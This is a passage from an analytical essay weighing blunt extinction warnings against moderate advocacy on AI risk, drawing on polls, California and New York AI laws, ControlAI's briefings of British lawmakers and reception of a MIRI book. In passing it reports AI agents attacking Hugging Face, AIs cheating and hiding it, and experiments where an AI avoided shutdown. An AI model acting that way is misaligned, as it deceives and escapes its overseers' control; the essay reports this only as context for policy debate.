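Those eight months included the letter calling for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* and the CAIS statement. They also included the release of GPT-4 and most of the public's first experience of ChatGPT, so Pew's question can't separate the effects of the warnings from those of the technology.

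The first Reuters poll came out on May 17, 2023, about two weeks before the CAIS statement, so that statement, at least, cannot explain the poll's 61%. The statement also did not make people curious for long. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England.

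Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 people in April 2023 and found that 51% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. The poll included a short account of the case against a pause. YouGov, using different wording, found about 60% in favor. So about half of the public already supported a limited pause when some moderates were avoiding talk of a halt because it sounded extreme.

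### The book and the turn against AI

In the Napolitan polls, the share of voters who called AI bad for America rose from 28% in July 2025 to 40% in December. If the earlier rounds had about 1,000 voters each, as the last one did, the change is too large to be sampling error. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in the middle of that period.

If the book caused the change, though, fear for humanity's future should have risen at least as much as general dislike of AI, and in the Reuters polls it didn't. The search data suggest that the cause was instead newspaper reports about young people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until those reports appeared in late August 2025, a few weeks before the book came out.

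Worries about work probably mattered too. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Among adults under 30, that share rose by 13 points, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points, more than in any other age group. Young adults have most of their careers ahead of them and reason to fear that AI will take entry-level jobs. Nothing suggests that they also read the most about superintelligence.

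In the summer of 2025, Soares wrote that if advocates did their job well, there was a real chance that politicians, journalists and "your neighbor" would be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of the year. The public largely did already. In an Ipsos poll that August, before the book went on sale, most respondents said that AI could put humanity's future at risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the insiders' warnings

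The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came too late to start the turn against AI. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already described Americans' views as souring while their use of AI rose. The attack could still have made people more afraid, and participants in the focus groups described earlier found the story persuasive. But most of them hadn't heard of it before the groups met in August, so it couldn't already have changed their views.

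Insiders' warnings then came in quick succession. Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, and within days newspapers around the world had reported Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Hinton warned Congress the same month, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

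Few warnings about AI have had better messengers or more publicity. Yet an Ipsos poll for Reuters, taken about three weeks after Amodei's essay, found that the share of voters who thought AI could put humanity's future at risk was about the same as a year earlier. The other polls that autumn can't show whether the warnings had an effect, because none of their questions about extinction is known to have been asked before in the same words.

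President Trump, by contrast, called warnings about AI a "hoax" and has often argued that limits would let China overtake the United States. At the end of September he announced that six companies had accepted voluntary safety principles. According to Reuters, there is no stated penalty for breaking them.

Trump's supporters may have followed him. In May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Biden's voters. In October 2026, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. The poll questions were worded differently, but that alone is unlikely to have reversed which party was more worried.

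The partisan gap may have opened recently. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 82% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should address it. It also found that 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported stricter regulation. The pollsters asked different questions of different samples, so the change needs confirming. If the change is real, it fits Amodei's earlier fear that alarm would polarize the issue, though the president's response could have polarized it regardless of the warnings' tone.

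### Concern without salience

A person can believe that AI might end humanity and still vote based on grocery prices. Pollsters distinguish concern, which people express when asked about AI, from salience, which is how high they rank AI among important problems.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's effects. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. A month later, the Reuters poll found 61% saying that AI could threaten humanity's future. These results are compatible, since a person can believe that several things could end the world without worrying much about any of them.

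The salience of AI was still low in June 2025. People in Seismic's survey, asked about important problems without a prompt about AI, ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Its salience has very probably risen since. AI has become a significant issue in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, and 74% of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected it to become more important in politics, although this was a forecast about other people. A better measure would be to ask an open question every month about the country's most important problem, and count how many people mention AI and how many of those mention extinction.

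Our adviser should therefore expect little from candidly telling voters that extinction is possible, since most of them already say so. Blunt advocates have more to gain by persuading people to care about it more than other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when an issue has low salience, lobbyists and institutions largely determine what happens, whatever the majority says it prefers.

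If the adviser has avoided mentioning extinction because she thinks voters would find the idea absurd, the polls suggest she has been wrong since at least May 2023. Her legislator may be making the same mistake about his voters, and she could show him the figures. He might still worry about how his party's leaders or the newspapers would react, which polls of the public don't measure.

Rethink Priorities also looked for hidden agreement of the kind Kuran studied. It asked people what percentage of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, but only 9% said they thought so themselves. People might have been hiding their own fears or overestimating everyone else's. One person speaking out could prompt many others to agree openly only if those who privately fear AI believed they were alone, and in either case the respondents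 didn't believe that. The legislators and experts MIRI has in mind may be different.

### How far voters would go

The public's view of AI policy falls between what moderate and blunt advocates call for. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

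In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. When the choice was between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it.

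If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to control such a system, those 82% agreed to what would amount to a ban for now. Most of them presumably think that standards could make control possible. So the blunt adviser has to convince voters of a fact about the technology, but needn't persuade them to adopt a strange new value. The 82% may also be inflated, because people tend to agree with sensible-sounding statements when they can only agree, disagree or say they aren't sure.

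### Shlegeris and Soares on what moved Washington

Shlegeris wrote in 2025 that better AI was almost the whole reason the Overton window had moved in Washington. He thought officials had become more receptive to the arguments and more willing to admit it. His claim could be true even though the public's belief in the danger stayed flat. In the discussion under the essay that MIRI published, Soares accepted that AI's progress had some effect but gave three reasons to think it mattered less than Shlegeris supposed.

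Soares began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and their reception was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. The dinner with an official who feared superintelligence took place in late 2024, before OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and before the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington with a cheap rival to American systems. Soares acknowledged that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek, but said officials had already been receptive enough to shock onlookers.

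This shows that the latest models weren't necessary. But by the summer of 2023, officials had had months to try ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was also out. To rule out capabilities as the explanation, he would need to know how the same offices would have received him in 2021.

Soares also argued that stories such as "the AI cheats and then hides it", and experiments in which an AI sometimes avoided being shut down, did at least as much to change minds as advances in capability. This is plausible, and the later focus groups support it. But the two explanations overlap, because a system has to be fairly capable before it can hide its cheating. His argument helps the case for candor only if somebody has to explain such incidents before they change minds.

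Finally, Soares guessed that much of the shift came from people who had spent two years presenting demonstrations and arguments to members of Congress, and that the blunt ones had moved opinion furthest and in a better direction. This guess is the claim that matters most for our adviser. The people who briefed officials saw how they reacted, but couldn't see how the same officials would have reacted to the news alone.

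A friend of Soares's who had helped write SB 1047 drew a more careful lesson from the early praise for the book, saying it showed that candor worked in 2025, but not that it would have worked in 2023. A blunt warning may persuade officials only after they have used an AI system that impresses them, and they may not see what the system implies until somebody tells them.

Public remarks by politicians don't settle the dispute either. After reading *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, Vice President J.D. Vance said he didn't know whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might continue. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed Vance was set on a race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem.

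### Whether advocates can steer the window

Some people who worry about extinction think that the Overton window, the range of respectable opinion, moves but that nobody can steer it, whether by tact or by bluntness. An adviser who softens her views now so that stronger ones will be acceptable in three years is making a very ambitious forecast. She has to predict how listeners will respond, how other people will respond to those listeners, and what journalists and opponents, who are making their own plans, will do with her words.

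Such forecasts look easier than they are because people remember successful arguments and rarely write about slogans that had no effect. Once most people supported gay marriage, for example, it was easy to tell a story about which arguments had changed their minds.

The critics' main example is "defund the police". After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, some activists adopted the slogan, believing that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look reasonable. Republicans tied it to Democratic candidates everywhere, and moderate Democrats spent the next two years distancing themselves from a policy most had never supported. Polls found that the slogan was unpopular even with Black voters who liked many of the reforms behind it. The experiments on invented protest groups, by contrast, included no opponent trying to make people confuse the moderates with the radicals.

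One reply is that the slogan may not have been a tactic. An activist might have sincerely believed that the police were too unjust to deserve their funding. She would have seen asking for milder reforms as softening her views to fit the window, and she might have expected politicians to ignore a milder request anyway. Whether people called the slogan honest or manipulative would depend on whether they agreed with her, so they might as well argue about policing instead.

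That reply answers the charge of dishonesty, but not the practical problem that opponents can tie moderates to a sincere slogan as easily as to a calculated one. MIRI may have good reasons to say what it believes, but it can't be confident that doing so will "shatter" the Overton window in the direction it wants.

The argument counts at least as much against moderates. Before 2023, many people who feared extinction spoke about vaguer or milder dangers while they built up credibility. Then ChatGPT made AI front-page news, and prominent people who had not taken part in this effort began talking about extinction. The moderates' earlier restraint had left some of them less ready to say plainly what they thought. Critics who give this account concede that it is the same kind of tidy hindsight they warn against, and that some of the patient work probably helped.

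The argument still leaves room for our adviser to choose her words sensibly for one legislator. She knows who he is, can watch his reaction, and can try again if he looks lost. Political strategy works best under those conditions. She can predict his response far better than she can predict what the country will tolerate in 2029, so a plan to stay quiet until acceptable opinion shifts deserves more suspicion than a decision to explain viruses before superintelligence.

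### What would tell the explanations apart

Polls taken a year or more apart are too infrequent to show which event changed opinion. The second-to-last Reuters poll came before every important event from the book to Amodei's essay, and the last came after them all, so even a large rise between the two would have had a dozen possible causes.

Monthly polls with the same wording would be much better at showing why opinion shifts. If incidents drive opinion, fear should jump within weeks of one and rise most among people who have heard about it. If improving AI is the cause, fear should rise even in months without a notable warning, and most among people who have used the newest systems. If candor is the cause, fear should rise after speeches and books, mainly among the people they reached. Each poll would need about 4,200 people to reliably detect a three-point change from 60%.

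Comparing countries would also help, because new AI models usually reach many countries at about the same time, while a book tour or a round of testimony reaches only some of them. Seismic could repeat its June 2025 questions in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. If fear of losing control has grown just as much where hardly anyone has heard of MIRI, MIRI is unlikely to be the cause.

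Timing alone can mislead even when polls are frequent, because better AI may prompt people to speak candidly. In January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before he would support drastic measures, and by September he was calling for the whole industry to slow down. If his essay changed minds, Soares could rightly credit the essay, and Shlegeris could rightly credit the AI systems that led Amodei to write it.

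An organization like MIRI could test whether its campaign changes public opinion by choosing at random which cities hear it first. It could hold talks, run advertisements and give local interviews in 50 of 100 American cities this spring, and visit the others in the autumn. All 100 cities would get the same new models and national news in the meantime. If fear of extinction rose more in the first 50 by summer, the campaign would be the most likely reason. The pollsters should ask people for a percentage, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard, because a question about what AI "could" do would miss someone whose estimate had risen from 2% to 40%.

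## Results of briefings, bills and campaigns

Without a controlled trial to cite, advocates of moderation and advocates of candor both argue from cases, such as a bill that a governor vetoed or a briefing campaign that won signatures. Nearly every account comes from somebody with a stake in the outcome. None includes a comparison group of similar legislators who heard a different message at the same time.

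Published cases are also a biased sample. Suppose that 100 blunt advisers each brief a legislator and 20 win an ally, while 30 of 100 moderate advisers do. The 20 successful blunt advisers write about it, but those who failed in either group don't. The 30 successful moderates also keep quiet, because their method depends on not embarrassing anyone. A reader then finds 20 successes for candor, none for moderation and no failures, and wrongly concludes that candor works better.

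### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Both sides cite SB 1047 as evidence. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California bill in February 2024. In its final form, it covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. The bill called the danger "critical harm" and didn't mention extinction. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from an engineered weapon, a cyberattack on infrastructure, or an AI system committing crimes with little human oversight.

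In his MIRI essay on courage, Soares recalls advising the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for enforceable rules. Legislators instead weakened the bill in August 2024, dropping a planned state agency and barring the attorney general from suing a careless developer before any harm had occurred. Both houses passed the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

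Soares's friend among the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid for politicians to understand. Newsom's explanation doesn't fully fit either view. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. His stated reasons may not be his real ones, and technology companies had lobbied hard against the bill.

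Soares's evidence that politicians misunderstood SB 1047 is thin. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect the big companies from competition. Neither man could vote on the California bill. Hinton and Bengio had publicly supported it, so people who followed the news had a good chance of learning what its backers feared. Soares also says that the bill more or less required annual safety reports. This description omits the audits and the shutdown requirement, and so makes the bill seem weaker than it was.

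Later events support his friend's view. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require them to hire auditors or be able to shut a model down. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 followed.

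This is about the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, since the state, sponsor and governor were the same and the request was weaker. But by then Newsom had also commissioned a report from outside experts, Anthropic had endorsed the new bill, and AI had improved for another year. Nobody sent Newsom the bill that Soares wanted, so Soares's advice remains untested.

SB 53 also covers a danger closer to what its more worried supporters fear. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI system that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The bill that passed required less than SB 1047 but still mentioned loss of control in plain terms, which suggests that drafters can moderate their demands without softening how they describe the harm.

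Passing a law is a success only if the law helps, but supporters of these laws seldom estimate how much of the extinction risk the laws would remove. Shlegeris thought that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of a takeover, and Amodei has called laws like SB 53 a starting point. Suppose our adviser thinks such a law would cut the risk by a tenth, from 40% to 36%. That would save over 300 million lives on average, making it one of the best laws ever passed, but nine tenths of the risk would remain. Someone at MIRI would probably put the cut much nearer to zero, since a company can publish a safety framework, follow it, and still build something it can't control.

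### ControlAI in the British Parliament

The most detailed record of blunt briefings comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts among them, so its staff sent cold emails and kept following up.

Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, opens by showing lawmakers the CAIS statement and letting them read the names under it. She explained in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that if she began by asserting that AI could cause extinction, a listener would ask how, and a policy adviser at a small nonprofit lacks the authority to persuade them alone. Some lawmakers are startled to find the heads of the AI companies among the names, and she tells them that she was too. She then explains how developers train AI systems and why they don't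 fully understand the result. If a parliamentarian suspects the executives of hype, she points out that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

She estimates that 80–85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Another interrupted her to ask what he could do about the risk, since he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do." After that she began mentioning practical steps earlier, which fits the finding that frightening messages are more effective when people believe the proposed remedy will work.

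At the end she asks for a signature on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which has three parts. The first cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs who have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second praises specialized AI but states that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." The third is a request that the government keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems."

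ControlAI showed a draft to several staffers and MPs, and all of them predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them. By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including a former minister for AI. This is the best single piece of evidence against the moderates in the record, because people who worked in Parliament had made a clear forecast about their own colleagues and were wrong.

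But the statement is blunt only about the harm, and it gives no probability. Signatories affirm only that eminent people have warned of extinction and that superintelligence would threaten security. They ask for a law that the governing party had already promised, although ControlAI thinks only a prohibition would be enough. García Martínez writes that her team could talk more directly about prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem, and a moderate could fairly describe that part of the method as strategic moderation.

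By the spring of 2025, a third of the lawmakers who had met ControlAI's team had signed. A year later, lgonza and a co-author put the rate for the whole campaign at about 48.5%. If both figures count the same thing, roughly 60% of the later meetings led to a signature. García Martínez describes a slow start, steady growth up to about 40 or 50 supporters, and then a much easier stretch in which supporters introduced their colleagues. This resembles the cascade Kuran describes among silent dissenters.

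Later signatures are weaker evidence about the message, because an MP may sign mainly because a trusted colleague has. By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 of them in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It had held a little over 160 meetings. At a signing rate of 48.5%, those meetings would account for about 80 signatures, so more than a third of the supporters would have signed without a briefing or before one began. García Martínez also names two outside causes. Harms such as sexualized deepfakes had become harder to ignore, and AI's progress had become visible in daily life.

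The conversion rate is also subject to selection effects. It leaves out everyone who ignored the emails or declined to meet, and people who agree to spend 45 minutes on the dangers of AI are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. About nine in ten of the country's parliamentarians haven't signed. The record also contains little evidence on whether a blunt adviser gets invited back, because only about ten of García Martínez's first 150 meetings were follow-ups.

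The same campaign allows a rough comparison of briefings with public pressure. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians over 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these led directly to between five and ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails. The emails may also have helped ControlAI get meetings with MPs, since García Martínez thinks they made the issue more salient to them.

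lgonza and the co-author also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. These are the closest in speed or structure:

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on leaving the EU) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (a binding climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
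| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |

ControlAI did this with about three people briefing politicians, on a subject few of them had heard of. The Big Ask had 200,000 letter-writers and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. So the result is impressive, though less so without the devolved legislatures, since the other campaigns in the table counted only Westminster. Both authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. The comparison with climate campaigns also doesn't show what the same three people would have achieved with a statement about bioweapons or jobs.

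### What the signatures led to

ControlAI has not yet produced a law, as the Big Ask did with the Climate Change Act, but it has prompted discussion of superintelligence. The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. In March, 11 MPs backed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister shut down data centers or AI models in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

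In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, and let the government restrict "precursors" that could contribute to building it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage the country's security by neutralizing or getting around the authorities. The request is as blunt as MIRI's, but the definition is based on national security and doesn't mention extinction.

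More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the ban. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Their letter drew about three quarters as many names in Westminster as the milder statement had by May, though not necessarily from the same people. Moderates might have expected far fewer. But the summer's attacks by AI agents, which came between the statement and the letter, may have made a ban easier to support.

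The bill is unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP without the government's backing, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Mondaq says its second reading is set for November 13 and expects it to go little further.

ControlAI has done best with people who have little power over legislation. Between late 2024 and late 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers, while lgonza credits ControlAI with about one. At the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. A backbencher risks little by signing a statement that ministers can ignore, but a minister who signed it would have to act on it.

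At least one signatory has gone well beyond the statement. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, that superintelligence should be prohibited, warning that it "could extinguish humanity" (Browne, 2026). His commentary is hard to dismiss as politeness towards a visitor, but he had worked for years on nuclear disarmament and may have needed less persuading than most.

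The campaign's public language has leaned towards security. In July 2026 *Fortune* profiled Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign through ControlAI, under the headline *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). A speaker who calls AI a security threat and also mentions extinction hides nothing, since a machine that could kill everyone would certainly be a security threat. A critic could still call this language moderation, because extinction is much worse than the term implies.

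By late autumn the strongest official proposals were coming from people who hadn't adopted ControlAI's message. A House of Commons committee asked for a regulator with legal powers to pause risky training, block a system's release and suspend services. These powers go well beyond anything in SB 53, but the committee argued for them largely on the grounds of economic growth. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security bill* reports that the committee estimated AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and believed businesses would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it. This is a strong example of a mild argument supporting a serious request, although the committee had also heard from former employees who questioned the industry's safety culture.

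On November 30, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and that AI was in danger of outrunning human control. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the government's AI Security Institute, which believes AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but isn't certain. He wants the G20 countries to sign an agreement on AI in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it, which include independent checks on developers and prompt incident reports but not a ban.

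The public record doesn't show what influenced Burnham most. ControlAI can point out that it had briefed the prime minister's office and spent two years making the subject respectable in Parliament. A moderate can reply that Burnham quoted cautious government scientists who admitted their doubts. He had also just spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack carried out with AI tools had disrupted the welfare department the week before.

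### Washington

ControlAI has also used its method abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counted 279 lawmakers briefed by March, and ControlAI has since reported more than 300 across Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In Canada, MPs and senators from several parties have signed ControlAI's statement calling for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. So some politicians will sign the full demand without first signing a milder one.

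ControlAI reports more about its effort in the United States than about its results. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and people from more than 90 offices. A conversion rate from Washington would be more informative than another from London, because American parties are divided over AI, while García Martínez found that a British politician's party made little difference to how a meeting went.

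Soares's best-known evidence from Washington is the dinner at which an elected official feared superintelligence more than the other guests dared to. The official held that view before the dinner began, so the anecdote shows that the guests misjudged one listener, but it is not evidence about whether candor changes minds. Soares writes that he had "started collecting anecdotes" of this sort, and someone who collects examples of a pattern will find more of them. He also mentions critics who suspect that officials just tell such guests what they want to hear.

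The Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress, reported a different experience. In a 2025 account quoted by García Martínez, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that he was shocked by how little the offices he visited knew. At least five were surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. One representative didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model to see how it works, and an official in a district office asked for material explaining what a data center is. If these offices were typical, most legislators hadn't rejected the blunt message or the mild one, because nobody had presented either one to them.

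The Center is hard to place on either side. It drafted a federal bill to license advanced AI, a far larger request than SB 1047, but much of the work Green-Lowe describes was patiently teaching basic facts. By May 2025 he was asking for donations to keep the Center open. Its experience is weak evidence about candor, since an advocate can run out of money whatever he says to Congress.

Moderates had their clearest success in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and safety tests. Politico reported that RAND, whose head gave the Senate that careful "I don't know", had helped to shape those requirements. Insiders had achieved in months something that no public campaign had. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Policies won by insiders can be lost when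 those insiders are replaced, but most executive orders are just as easy to revoke, even those backed by popular campaigns.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book was the largest test of MIRI's strategy, and the institute had not been very productive before it. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe describes a team that began 2024 with two people, hired three more and missed its target date for launching a new website. Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published. Everyone agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but they disagreed about how audiences think, which the communications manager came to see as a major obstacle to publishing. They began testing messages and ended the year with hypotheses they still needed to test. If blunt speech helped change Washington's mood in 2024, it probably did so mainly in private meetings, because MIRI said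 comparatively little in public.

Soares reports that before publication, he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one didn't have time. That is a striking response to a book with such a title, and it counts against the idea that serious people recoil from the word "extinction". But with only seven people, even if the sample were random, the share of such professionals who would praise the book could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. The sample also wasn't random, because Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask.

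Soares is unusually open about how people responded to requests for endorsements. Very famous people rarely replied to cold emails, and most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. People with a distant personal connection to the authors mostly responded well. He couldn't recall any such approach that failed but thought there had probably been a few. The table he and his colleagues used to track their attempts "quickly devolved into chaos," so readers can't work out the success rate for each kind of person. An endorsement also doesn't imply full agreement, since someone can think that a book deserves readers without believing that everyone will die.

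Several members of Congress praised the book in private, but in the summer of 2025 none of them would endorse it in public. Soares took the private praise as a sign that society was ready for the conversation. A moderate could take the public silence as proof that the Overton window is real and that politicians are aware of it. Both are probably right, because it seems that the argument didn't offend these politicians but that they expected it to offend other people.

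The book sold quickly enough to reach the *New York Times* bestseller list, but some of the buyers already agreed with it. Soares had asked sympathizers to order early so that the book would make such lists. Sales also don't show whether readers finished the book or believed it.

Critics were divided. *New Scientist*'s reviewer thought the case superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the argument depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities that the book doesn't properly defend. MacAskill also found the argument unconvincing. These reviews support one of the moderates' warnings, that claiming near-certainty invites people to attack the certainty. But a milder book might not have been reviewed at all, and the critics did at least discuss whether AI will kill everyone.

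A year after the book was published, some politicians were publicly asking for most of what it demands. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause work on advanced AI until the country has safety rules. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reported that the pause would apply to systems that take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. After the November 2026 midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, a federal department for AI and a permanent ban.

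Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that asked for audits and safety plans. The range of proposals that a member of Congress will sign had clearly shifted, as Soares had hoped, and the bills disproved any claim made in 2025 that no American legislator would ever propose a ban. Yet the first members to propose one may be those who had the least to lose by looking radical. The summer's attacks by AI agents came after the book and before the bills, and nobody has shown that Sanders or Casar would have stayed silent without the book. Nor has anyone shown that a halt has become more likely to pass, and both versions of the bill were still in committee.

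### A march and a petition

In February 2026 PauseAI held its largest protest so far, in London. About 300 people came, and the organizers called it a major step forward. Around the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town against a proposed data center collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead.

Comparing the petition with PauseAI's march isn't fair, though critics of extinction messages like to do it. Signing a petition takes a minute, while marching takes most of a day. The petitioners also wanted to stop one building near their homes, which their local officials had the power to do, whereas nobody in London can alone stop a worldwide industry, as the marchers wanted. A better test would compare PauseAI's march with one in the same city about AI and jobs, with the same publicity and an equally distant goal.

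Even so, the gap between the two movements is too large for the form of protest to fully explain. More than 800 community groups in 49 states are organizing against data centers, and in 2025 local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction. Landes cites a count in which voters considered about 45 local ballot measures on data centers in the 2026 midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones. No campaign about extinction has mobilized people on close to that scale. This fits the message tests, in which nearby harms moved more people to act.

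These residents' victories don't yet do much to prevent extinction, though a moderate who fears it could try to recruit them. They mostly objected to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A company that loses one site can look for another, so the planned computing power may just be built later or elsewhere. If the developer in Pennsylvania had offered cheaper electricity and a quieter building, many of the 1,800 might have had no reason to sign, and any AI trained there would have been just as dangerous.
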